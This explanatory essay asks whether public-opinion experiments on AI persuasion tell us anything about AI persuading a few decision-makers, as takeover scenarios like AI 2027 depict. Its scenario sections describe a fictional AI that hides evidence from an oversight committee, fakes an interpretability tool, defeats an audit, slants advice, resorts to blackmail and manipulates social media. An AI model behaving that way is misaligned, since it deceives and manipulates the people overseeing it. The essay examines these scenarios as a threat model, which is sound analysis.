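# Persuading a few decision-makers versus moving mass public opinion with AI

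## Two kinds of persuasion and the one that takeover scenarios describe

AI persuasion is the use of AI systems to change what people believe or do, through messages or conversations. Most research on it concerns the public. An experimenter recruits a few thousand adults, has a chatbot argue with them about a policy, and measures how far their opinions move. Writers who worry that AI systems might take control away from humans often picture AI persuading a handful of officials and company executives who decide whether a powerful system keeps running. Results about the public may not carry over to these decision-makers.

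Mass persuasion means changing the opinions or votes of a large public. Its effect depends on the average shift, since no single person matters much. Persuasion of decision-makers means changing what a few identified people with authority decide. An average is of little use there because the outcome depends on individual decisions, such as whether a minister signs an order.

| | Mass persuasion | Persuasion of decision-makers |
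|---|---|---|
| Target | Thousands to millions of people, mostly strangers to the persuader | A few named people with authority |
| Duration | Often minutes: one message or one chat | Often months or years of repeated contact |
| Channel | Social media, text messages, public chatbots | Letters, meetings, briefings, a regular place among advisers |
| Test of success | Average opinion moves, or enough votes change | A particular person makes a particular decision |

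The EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for companies that build general-purpose models, on 10 July 2025 (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The code's definition of "harmful manipulation" includes both kinds of persuasion, since it covers the targeting of "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers" (European Partnership for Democracy, *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment*, 2025).

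The two kinds of persuasion overlap. Because legislators answer to voters, a campaign can influence legislators by first changing public opinion, or by making it look as though public opinion has changed.

### What *AI 2027* depicts

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a month-by-month story of how AI might develop, and it depicts decision-makers under AI influence in detail. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors released it in April 2025. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and they present the story as one of many possible futures. It shows what they think persuasion would have to achieve, though it cannot show that persuasion would work.

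A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds a series of increasingly capable AI systems. By September 2027 its safety team has found circumstantial evidence that one of them, Agent-4, is working against the company. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo, the public is furious, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The chief executive, feigning neutrality, proposes adding safety training and closer monitoring while continuing at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using the system.

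Humans make that entire case to the committee. The vote is also close enough that two members changing sides would have reversed it. In the story's alternative ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way, which AI Futures Project attributes to "immense public pressure" and the members' own fears about the system. Mass opinion therefore matters in the story as one of the influences on the committee's ten members.

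In *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors, AI persuasion becomes central in November, with Agent-5, the successor that Agent-4 designs. Agent-5 can learn from the company's internal messages and predict which evidence would make the committee call a sudden halt and which would make it extend more trust. The committee never sees damaging evidence, and it receives reassuring evidence quickly and in polished form. In an example from a footnote, Agent-5 builds a fake interpretability tool (software that is supposed to reveal what a model is thinking) that gives accurate results in every test case but wrongly declares the model's thoughts benign. The persuasion depends little on eloquence, because the committee reasons from a record that the system under suspicion has prepared. *AI 2027* does not treat this as a hard task, because the committee had already decided that things were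 probably fine and nothing had visibly gone wrong since.

Meanwhile, China offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause development, and most Americans favour negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop while winning. He nods, and the race continues. The public already holds an opinion that could have ended the race, but it doesn't sway the President, whose decision is the only one that counts.

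Access to Agent-5 is expensive and restricted, but by December Cabinet-level officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can consult it directly, and almost everyone with access does so for hours a day. It gains influence in small steps, by subtly slanting its advice and by brokering favours, telling one politician what another is interested in. Officials who refuse to use it lose influence to rivals who accept. It resorts to something like blackmail only when it is extremely sure it won't be caught.

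In AI 2027, the general public gets Agent-5 in 2028, by which time humans have probably already missed their last plausible chance of control. Ordinary sceptics do mellow after long conversations with the system, but only after the outcome is settled.

### The "Superpersuasion" note

Superpersuasion means persuasive ability well beyond that of the best humans and, in its strongest sense, the ability to convince anyone of anything. In a note attached to the December chapter, AI Futures Project says it is not sure that even a superintelligence could get a typical person to betray his country by typing some text to him, so it leaves persuasion that strong out of the plot.

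Kokotajlo and Lifland don't rule them out. In a footnote, they cite the AI Box experiment, a game in which one player plays a confined AI and tries to persuade the other to release it. They report that the AI player has won some of these games and lost others, and they find the wins surprising because the other player only has to refuse. The results are weak evidence about officials, who would have more at stake than the players of a game.

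The plot relies on ordinary corporate politics and lobbying, done very well. Agent-5 has an advantage over human lobbyists because it gives better advice than anyone else, gives it sooner, and reacts faster to events. There is a plausible case for trusting it, which many important people already believed. Officials also have the opposition party, voters and China to worry about.

AI 2027 says its story would make sense even if Agent-5 were "only as good at politics, lobbying, strategy, charisma, etc. as a typical corporate lobbyist", although in the story it is far better than the best of them.

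Existing evidence can help test this part of the scenario. Nobody can run a trial on a superintelligence, but there are many corporate lobbyists, and political scientists have studied them at length. The claim is roughly that a persuader with ordinary lobbying skill, regular access to a few officials and a credible reason for them to trust it can keep those officials on a course that suits the persuader. If even well-connected lobbyists seldom change decisions, the claim is in doubt, and the scenario would have to rely on superhuman ability, which it describes as unnecessary.

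The comparison needs some care, though, because it equalises only skill. In the scenario, Agent-5 spends hours a day with nearly every senior official in the capital, writes the reports that officials use to judge whether to trust it, and runs as 400,000 copies with a shared memory. A typical lobbyist has none of these advantages. If lobbyists achieve little mainly because they can't get enough time with officials, that would count against the scenario much less than a finding that officials hear them out and remain unmoved.

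Agent-5's task in November 2027 is to keep a committee from reversing its earlier decision. Evidence on how lobbyists help officials who already agree with them is therefore at least as relevant to the story as evidence on how they convert opponents.

A commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, doubts that the persuasive skill "needs to be that good". The commenter thinks most of the influence would come from the trust that AI systems earn by being visibly useful to decision-makers, and from controlling the information those people see. This is one person's judgement, not a research finding, but if it is right, an experiment that measures how well a chatbot argues in a single conversation leaves out most of what would matter in a takeover.

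### A scenario that also needs voters

A later story from the same group, *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025), gives the public a larger part. In it, a chief executive secretly trains his company's AI systems to be loyal to him. Kastner presented the story as one of a few that seemed to him about equally likely. According to AI Futures Project, the team's guesses at the probability that some chief executive uses AI to become dictator, if the AIs themselves do not take over, range from 2% to 20%.

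Its early moves are private. Some members of the Oversight Committee consider seizing more power for themselves, and Agent-4 talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. Agent-5 and the committee then lobby the government to merge the rival American projects into one. Rival executives who suspect a trick demand an audit, which Agent-5 defeats by technical means.

The method changes in late 2028, when Agent-5 runs the algorithms of most social media sites, or at least writes the code for them. It quietly promotes flattering stories about the chief executive and demotes critical ones. It also writes his speeches and tells him what to post. He never runs for office himself, but a politician with close ties to him wins the presidential election and appoints him special adviser. The chief executive then replaces the President's other advisers with his own people, one by one.

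In the story, mass persuasion helps decide who holds office, which private persuasion could not easily do. In a comment on the story, Kastner imagines the system nudging people all over the internet, with nudges fitted to demographic groups and to individuals. This part of the story depends on whether such methods can shift average opinion far enough to swing an election. Experiments with the public come much closer to measuring that than to measuring what happens in the Oversight Committee's meeting room.

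### How to read a persuasion experiment

Those experiments share a design. For example, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with a randomly assigned persuader, either an AI or a human, and rated the proposal again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. AI did better than skilled human persuaders.

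Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and every other trait, including those nobody measured. If the groups differ afterwards, the conversation is the likely cause, and chance is the only other serious explanation. But people's answers also drift when they are asked the same question twice, and a pleasant chat about anything might make them more agreeable. To account for this, the researchers had a comparison group chat with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic and measured every effect against that group.

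People who talked with ordinary crowd workers (members of the public paid to do small online jobs) ended 4.7 percentage points above the comparison group, and people who talked with AI ended 8.2 points above that. If the comparison group finished at 50 on the 0–100 scale, people who talked with crowd workers would have finished near 55 and those who talked with AI near 63.

Percentage points are easy to confuse with per cent. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), another experiment with British adults, a fixed message from GPT-4o moved opinion by about 7 percentage points, and conversation with the same model moved it by about 10. The difference was 2.94 points, which made conversation 41% more persuasive than the message.

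The 8.2-point figure has a 95% confidence interval from 6.7 to 9.7. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. This interval is well above zero, so chance is a poor explanation of the difference. By contrast, when Hackenburg and colleagues coached elite competitive debaters, the debaters' effect rose by 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. That result is compatible with a modest improvement, no change, or a slight decline.

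An average also hides how the change is distributed. The reported figure would be the same if everyone had moved by 8 points or if one person in ten had moved by 82 and the rest not at all. A campaign manager can work with the average alone, but someone who needs two particular members of a ten-person committee to switch sides has to know how those two would respond.

A change in someone's rating also doesn't show that they would decide differently. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) notes that until recently almost all the evidence concerned attitudes, and it tests whether conversations with AI also lead people to act, for instance by signing a petition. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained a month later. That is substantial for a chat of about nine minutes, but it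 is weak evidence about the effect of an adviser who is there every day.

### Where evidence exists and where it is rare

There is now a good deal of direct evidence on mass persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues alone analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They mention that persuasive AI could affect lobbying and the judgement of people who audit AI systems, but their participants were members of the public.

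Evidence on decision-makers comes mostly from research on humans persuading humans, which covers who gets a meeting, whether lobbying changes decisions, and how officials revise their beliefs in response to evidence. The evidence involving AI comes from field experiments in which AI-written letters were randomly assigned to sitting legislators. These experiments provide evidence about access, meaning whether a persuader gets a decision-maker's attention at all.

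Studies rarely test the combination that *AI 2027* depicts, in which a conversational AI tries to persuade officeholders about matters they have the power to decide. This is partly because large samples of officeholders are hard to get. The width of a confidence interval shrinks with the square root of the number of people tested, so a trial with a twentieth of the participants has an interval about four and a half times as wide. The crowd workers in the British study held about 1,100 conversations. With about 55 legislators in each group, and answers that varied as much as the public's, an 8.2-point effect would have a confidence interval from roughly 1.5 to 15. A trial of that size could barely detect the largest effects seen in the public and would miss most smaller ones.

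## Experiments with members of the public

Recent experiments had suggested that chatbots could match or beat crowd workers at changing political opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI could also beat skilled persuaders with strong reasons to try. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. Three concerned ten British policy proposals, and the fourth concerned donations to a charity. Participants did not know whether their partner was a person or a machine. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in the policy experiments the researchers told them all to argue with facts and evidence.

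### AI against skilled human persuaders

The researchers worked to find strong opponents for the AI. In a four-round tournament, 1,154 crowd workers competed, and 87 of the best went on to the main experiment. The researchers also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters picked the ten proposals themselves, choosing those they expected to argue best, and spent about eight paid hours on research. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and a typical canvasser had already held about 10,000 conversations on the job. All three groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

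| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect against the comparison group (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

These leads are all unlikely to be due to chance. Even the smallest, over the debaters, has a 95% confidence interval of 3.1 to 6.1 points. Skill helped the humans. The debaters moved opinion nearly twice as far as ordinary crowd workers did, but only about two-thirds as far as AI did.

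A group average could hide a few exceptional individuals, the people a lobbying firm would hire, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each persuader. The best individual, a debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI in the same experiments. The method pulls extreme scores towards the group average, which could understate the effect of an unusually good persuader, so the researchers repeated the analysis without that adjustment. Three of the 318 estimates were then significantly above AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance alone.

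Forty-three of the debaters returned for another experiment after eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them argue with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims, but their persuasiveness did not clearly improve. Their gap to AI narrowed from 6.0 points to 4.1. (These gaps compare the debaters with AI in the same experiment. The 4.6 in the table uses AI's results from all three policy experiments, which were a little lower on average.)

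The AI lost its advantage over coached expert debaters when the researchers limited it to about human speed and length. A debater typically took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. A version of the AI that had to wait about 92 seconds and keep its messages to about 55 words tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The AI's advantage over them therefore came from the amount it could write, or from something that goes along with that amount.

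### The claim-density account

Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra text persuades because it carries more information. They measured this by claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed version about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI, differences in the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

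The participants' ratings of their partners support the same conclusion. People rated the slowed AI nearly 12 points lower than the fast one on the strength of its arguments and on how much they felt they had learned. Ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by only about half as much.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, researchers randomly assigned the AI one of eight strategies. Instructing it to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The plain instruction outperformed both moral reframing (recasting the issue in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (which relies on listening and personal experience). Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

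These results don't explain why making more claims should persuade more people. Each claim might make the case slightly more persuasive, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a given person finds convincing, or people might take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. Hackenburg and colleagues say they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data.

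The debaters' results also fit the account less well than the 89% suggests. If 1.6 extra claims amounted to a 54% increase, coaching took them from about three claims per conversation to between four and five. The slowed AI made about 12 and only tied with them, so the debaters seem to have been more persuasive per claim.

A more serious difficulty is that the same facts-and-evidence instruction can make a model less persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the instruction on newer models in two experiments on American policy issues, with 19,145 participants. It measured the share of people who ended up on the chatbot's side, rather than average agreement on a 0–100 scale. The instruction raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. The effect of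 GPT-4.1, an older model, also fell, from 17.1 to 12.7. Averaged over all the models, the instruction made no clear difference.

Newer models may already use plenty of facts without being told to, which could explain why the instruction stopped helping but not why GPT-5 lost nearly half its effect. Chen and colleagues also had an AI model rate 4,790 conversations for the strategies they contained. Conversations that stressed named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others, while those that urged people to take a concrete step were much more persuasive. These are correlations, and a conversation can contain many factual claims without naming a source for any of them, so the ratings don't directly contradict the claim counts. Claim density describes the British results well but is much less well supported as a general rule about how AI persuades.

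Accuracy seems to have mattered little in the British conversations, where accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants were also poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had "lied or made things up".

In one part of *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, researchers told a model to make up information. It made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. When told to use facts, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, but only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, and participants did not penalise them. An official's staff can check a briefing before the official acts on it, so a persuader who relies on making many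 claims might do worse with officials than with someone chatting online for 15 minutes.

### Model size, training and personal information

We could infer little from 2025 results about the systems in a takeover story if persuasive power grew quickly with model size. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* examined this with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's initial training added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equal in size, differed by 3.5 points, presumably because of post-training, the adjustments a developer makes after initial training.

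The researchers also tried training AI specifically to persuade. They built a second model that predicted how far a reply would change someone's mind, had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points from the same procedure. The researchers estimate that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

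Personal information about participants made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions nine further details such as age, gender and party. This added 0.43 points on average, and less than a full point in every version. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Interactive messages did no better in their studies either, which conflicts with the 41% advantage for conversation in the British data. The British experiments are probably the better guide on that point because they were exceptionally large.

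Both results are weak evidence of what an AI adviser could do with personal knowledge of an official. Someone's age and party are weak clues to what would change their mind. In the scenario AI 2027, Agent-5 has read the company's internal messages and knows which politicians want what from one another. No experiment with the public has given an AI that kind of information.

### From opinions to actions

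The fourth British experiment measured donations to Save the Children, comparing Claude Opus 4.6 with eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, participants could give it any part of a £1 bonus. Those who talked with a canvasser gave about 7p more than people who had chatted about a neutral topic, and those who talked with AI gave about 21p more. This is an impressive result for AI because the canvassers knew the cause well, though the sums were tiny.

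*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports larger experiments on a more political act, signing a petition. The 14,779 British participants each discussed one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. To sign, they had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and by 19.7 in the other.

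The researchers then tested whether the versions of the AI that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures, and found no sign that they did. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, the correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. These estimates are very imprecise because they are based on so few conditions. A standard calculation gives a range of roughly −0.5 to 0.5 for the first and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relation.

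Arguing with facts about the issue was the best strategy for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others. If this holds elsewhere, the density of factual claims explains changes of opinion but has little to do with whether people act.

In an exploratory analysis in the same work, opinions moved mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. This analysis matters more for decision-makers because, in AI 2027, Agent-5 has to keep a committee acting on a view that most of its members already hold. Getting sympathisers to act is closer to that task than converting opponents is, and AI appears to do it well, at least when the action takes little effort.

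### Voters and political campaigns

Real campaigns have far less success than the persuaders in these experiments. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017), by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, combined 40 field experiments on how advertising and contact from campaigns, such as a canvasser's visit, affect Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. The average effect was zero. Kalla and Broockman added nine experiments of their own, which increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold, and the average effect was again zero.

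They found two exceptions. Campaigns could persuade when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign had invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. Contact long before election day also had an effect when researchers measured it immediately, but the effect faded. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading*, Kalla and Broockman's summary for practitioners, describes an organisation that used early experiments to find pockets of persuadable voters. In one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than ordinary targeting would have. Some voters can therefore be persuadable even when the average effect is zero, but the campaign has to find them.

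The British canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points in paid text conversations. Those conversations were about policy proposals, and people have weaker loyalties to policies than to parties, so a direct comparison with American elections would be unfair. Still, the contrast suggests that much of the persuasion in these experiments, whether by humans or AI, comes from the setting, in which someone agrees to discuss a political question for several minutes and stays to the end.

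Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested AI on the harder task of changing people's preferences between candidates. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), they randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election. The conversations had larger effects than video advertisements usually do. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

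An expert commented in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* that the effects were smaller in the United States than elsewhere and that nobody measured actual votes. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), which could have made them more guarded or more willing to play along. Arguments about policy worked better than those about the candidates' personalities, which agrees with the British findings on information.

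Comparing AI with campaigns fairly requires testing both on the same kind of audience. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) did this with more than 10,000 participants and found that chatbots and real campaign videos were about equally persuasive.

Chen and colleagues got better results with the newer models they tested in August 2025 for their 2026 comparison. Support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition rose by 20.3 percentage points with chatbots and 13.5 with an advertisement. The figures for the minimum wage were 13.6 and 5.9, but this comparison is weaker because a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page and the researchers had to adapt a figure from their earlier experiment. In both cases the advertisement lasted no more than a minute, while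 the chatbot conversation ran for about seven turns. A campaign would have to persuade voters to give the chatbot that extra time.

### The cost of getting people to listen

Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of persuading a voter with a chatbot. They reasoned that people have to receive a message before they can accept it, and that experiments that pay participants skip the first step. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk with a chatbot. Spending $199.74 produced 55 conversations, or $3.68 each including the cost of running the model. They assumed that a conversation has a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, so persuading one voter takes 20 conversations and costs about $74. Offering people $1 to take part lowered the estimate to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, an online panel of paid survey participants, lowered it to $48.

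For comparison, they priced a YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip at $50 per thousand showings. They assumed it would have only 1% of its effect in the experiment, because people at home pay less attention. On that assumption, it would persuade one viewer in 2,000, at a cost of $100 per person persuaded.

So AI looks cheaper, but the calculation doesn't settle the question. The result depends heavily on that 1%, which was the lowest guess among the 12 experts consulted. The researchers chose it because campaign effects in the field are usually tiny and experts tend to be overconfident. The median guess was 14%, which would put the cost of the advertisement at about $7 per persuaded voter, far below any of the chatbot figures. The chatbot estimates also assume that conversations are as effective in ordinary life as in the experiment. If they were half as effective, the cost would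 be between $96 and $148. A "persuaded voter" here is someone who has changed their mind about a policy, and they may still vote the same way as before.

It is more convincing about scale. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, only 73, less than 1%, wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If 130 million American adults saw the same advertisement and responded at the same rate, the campaign would get about 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000 people. Recruiting Prolific's entire American membership, about 110,000 people, would persuade 5,500.

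The total change in opinion is the number of people reached multiplied by the average shift. In the British policy experiments, AI shifted opinion less than three times as much as ordinary crowd workers did, but reach can vary by a factor of thousands. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2025 preprint by Ben Tappin, one of their co-authors, for the general finding that exposure to digital content varies far more than its persuasiveness does. A campaign that can get many people to talk to a moderately persuasive chatbot would therefore change opinion more than one with a highly persuasive chatbot that few people use.

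A few dollars per conversation is a minor expense for anyone trying to influence only ten committee members. The main difficulty is getting those particular people to listen, and spending money on advertisements does little to help.

### How quickly the effects fade

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted everyone who had taken part. In the policy experiments, 2,782 people rated the proposals again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About a seventh of AI's original effect remained, and its lead over humans had shrunk to 1.5 points. In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect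 on how much they gave.

Experiments that measured the effect sooner found that more of it remained. About 40% remained after a month in *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, and roughly a third after more than a month in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that a rise of about 13 percentage points in support for the tuition policy had shrunk to about 5 after five weeks. Most of the loss seems to come early, although these experiments used different models and questions, so their results don't form a single decay curve.

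This suggests that an election campaign should talk to people shortly before they vote. It matters much less for an adviser, who can return to the subject the next day. Hackenburg and colleagues say that future work should test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or build on it. If each conversation adds to the last, an adviser could achieve much more than a single conversation does. But people might also stop changing their views after the first or second.

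### What these designs cannot show about officials

Officials usually know more about the matters they decide than members of the public do. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people at the 25th percentile of knowledge about the issue and 5.4 points among those at the 75th. But someone at the 75th percentile of an online panel may only follow the news closely, while a minister may have spent years on a bill, so it isn't safe to assume the trend holds for officials. The figures also measure only AI's lead over humans, not how far knowledgeable people moved in total.

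Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. These are raw shares with no comparison group subtracted, so they include some people who would have crossed the midpoint anyway because answers drift. The 16.5-point difference between AI and human persuaders is more reliable because drift affects both. Moving from 45 to 55 on a private scale counts as a conversion and has no consequences for the participant, whereas an official who changes position may have to explain it to a party, to voters or to colleagues who relied on the earlier one.

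AI's persuasive advantage also depends on how fast and how much it can write. Its lead over coached debaters vanished when it had to write at human speed and length. Officials spend much of their day in short meetings or reading briefing notes of a page or two, which impose similar limits, and an AI working within those limits might be no more persuasive than a good human adviser. But an official who spends hours a day typing questions to an AI, as officials do in AI 2027, would restore the advantage it had in the experiments.

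The human persuaders were strangers to the people they tried to persuade, a disadvantage that lobbyists and political aides often don't have. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. AI could eventually benefit from trust as well, if officials came to rely on it for other work. The experiments tested neither case. Their participants were also paid volunteers who had agreed to the conversation in advance, whereas an official can decline a meeting or leave a letter to an assistant.

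Finally, the participants heard from only one persuader, on one side of the issue, and gave their rating immediately afterwards. An official may hear from opponents of the proposal, civil servants and other committee members before making a decision, sometimes over several months. None of these experiments measured how much of AI's effect would remain after a competent reply.

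## Field experiments with letters to legislators

In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, sent AI-written letters to state legislators across the United States. The legislators did not know they were taking part in an experiment.

Kreps and Kriner wanted to know whether a language model would make it easier to astroturf, that is, to make an organised campaign look like spontaneous public support. In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* (2023), they describe the public comments submitted in 2017 on the net neutrality rules of the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator. One organised campaign submitted more than 8 million comments, and a college student on the other side used a script to submit 7 million more. This was easy to detect because only 6% of the 21.7 million comments were unique. A language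 model can remove that clue by wording every message differently.

### How Kreps and Kriner ran the experiment

Undergraduates from a student political society wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, policing, taxes, health and education. Kreps and Kriner gave 12 of these letters, one for each side of each issue, to GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model. They used it to generate 100 new letters for each side of each issue, 1,200 in all, according to Cornell University's *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (2023).

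To make the emails look ordinary, the researchers invented senders by combining common first names from Social Security records with common surnames from the census, Gothamist reports. They phoned about 30 legislators' offices in seven states to ask how much email arrived each week, and chose to send one email every other day to avoid looking like spam. A program then sent 32,398 emails to more than 7,100 legislators, about five each, in a random mix of human-written and AI-written emails.

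The legislators answered 17.3% of the human letters and 15.4% of the AI letters. This gap of 1.9 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.1 to 2.7 points if each email is treated as an independent observation. In relative terms, the AI letters were 11% less likely to get a reply, which makes the gap look somewhat larger than the tiny one most accounts of the experiment describe.

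The gap also varied by issue. On gun control and health, the two kinds of letter had almost identical reply rates, and on education the AI letters did slightly better, though chance could explain that. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, AI letters trailed by about 4 percentage points. If human letters on those three issues drew replies at the average rate, the AI letters drew nearly a quarter fewer. GPT-3 sometimes strayed from its assigned political position, especially in right-wing letters on gun control, but these lapses don't explain the pattern, because gun control showed almost no gap.

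Published accounts of the experiment differ on which of two letters against gun control GPT-3 wrote. Kreps and Kriner's article for Brookings prints the openings of both letters and attributes the angrier one to a student and the polite one to GPT-3. The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians* prints the same openings with the attributions reversed. Kreps and Kriner's version is more likely to be right because they ran the experiment.

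### What gave the letters away

At the end, the researchers told the legislators about the deception, and several wrote back to explain what had made them suspicious. Their reasons had little to do with the quality of the arguments. Some disregarded any email whose sender did not claim to live in their district. Others represented districts so small that an unfamiliar name made them suspicious. A legislator from a less affluent district said his constituents "write like they talk", so he had treated the more formal AI letters as spam or as mail from elsewhere.

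A few letters contained obvious mistakes. One introduced its author as Rebecca Johnson, a single father. The legislator who received it agreed with its position on guns, asked politely about the name, and requested a face-to-face meeting. This presumably counted as a reply to an AI letter, although the legislator had noticed something was wrong. The request also showed a limit of the method, because an invented constituent cannot attend a meeting.

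In another case, a letter in the voice of a 15-year-old girl describing a friend's abortion fooled the legislator, who thanked "Margaret" for urging support for wider access to reproductive health care.

### What a reply measures

Kreps and Kriner reason that legislators have little time, so an office will not answer a message that looks robotic or nonsensical. Other researchers have used reply rates to detect discrimination by sending the same kind of request under Hispanic, Black or Muslim names. A reply shows that an office treated the letter as worth answering, which is a modest form of access.

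The experiment does not show that the letters changed any legislator's views or votes. Every legislator received letters, so there was no group without letters to compare them with. The researchers also randomised the political side of each letter, so most legislators received some letters from the left and some from the right. Any effects on their votes would have tended to cancel out.

The human letters were also a fairly weak standard of comparison. Students at a university in New York State wrote them to legislators all over the country, so the letters had few of the local details that a real constituent might mention. The experiment shows that GPT-3 could nearly match these students, but not how either would compare with constituents who include such details.

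On the other hand, a letter can have influence without getting a reply. In the New Republic article, a former congressman from New York recalls that the memos his staff prepared before a vote usually included a tally of constituents' emails and calls. An unanswered AI letter could still have gone into such a tally. The share of AI letters that had some influence could therefore be higher or lower than 15.4%.

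Reply rates also depend on what counts as a reply. PoliticsHome describes an experiment in which researchers sent policy questions to British MPs. In it, 63% of the MPs sent a holding response, but only 46% sent a substantive answer.

### Six years later

The experiment used GPT-3, which is now obsolete, and took place two years before ChatGPT was released. A current model would seldom make mistakes such as describing a woman called Rebecca as a single father. A campaign could also take its senders' names from a voter database, as John Kaehny of the watchdog group Reinvent Albany pointed out to Gothamist. Legislators could then no longer catch fake letters by checking whether the sender lives in the district.

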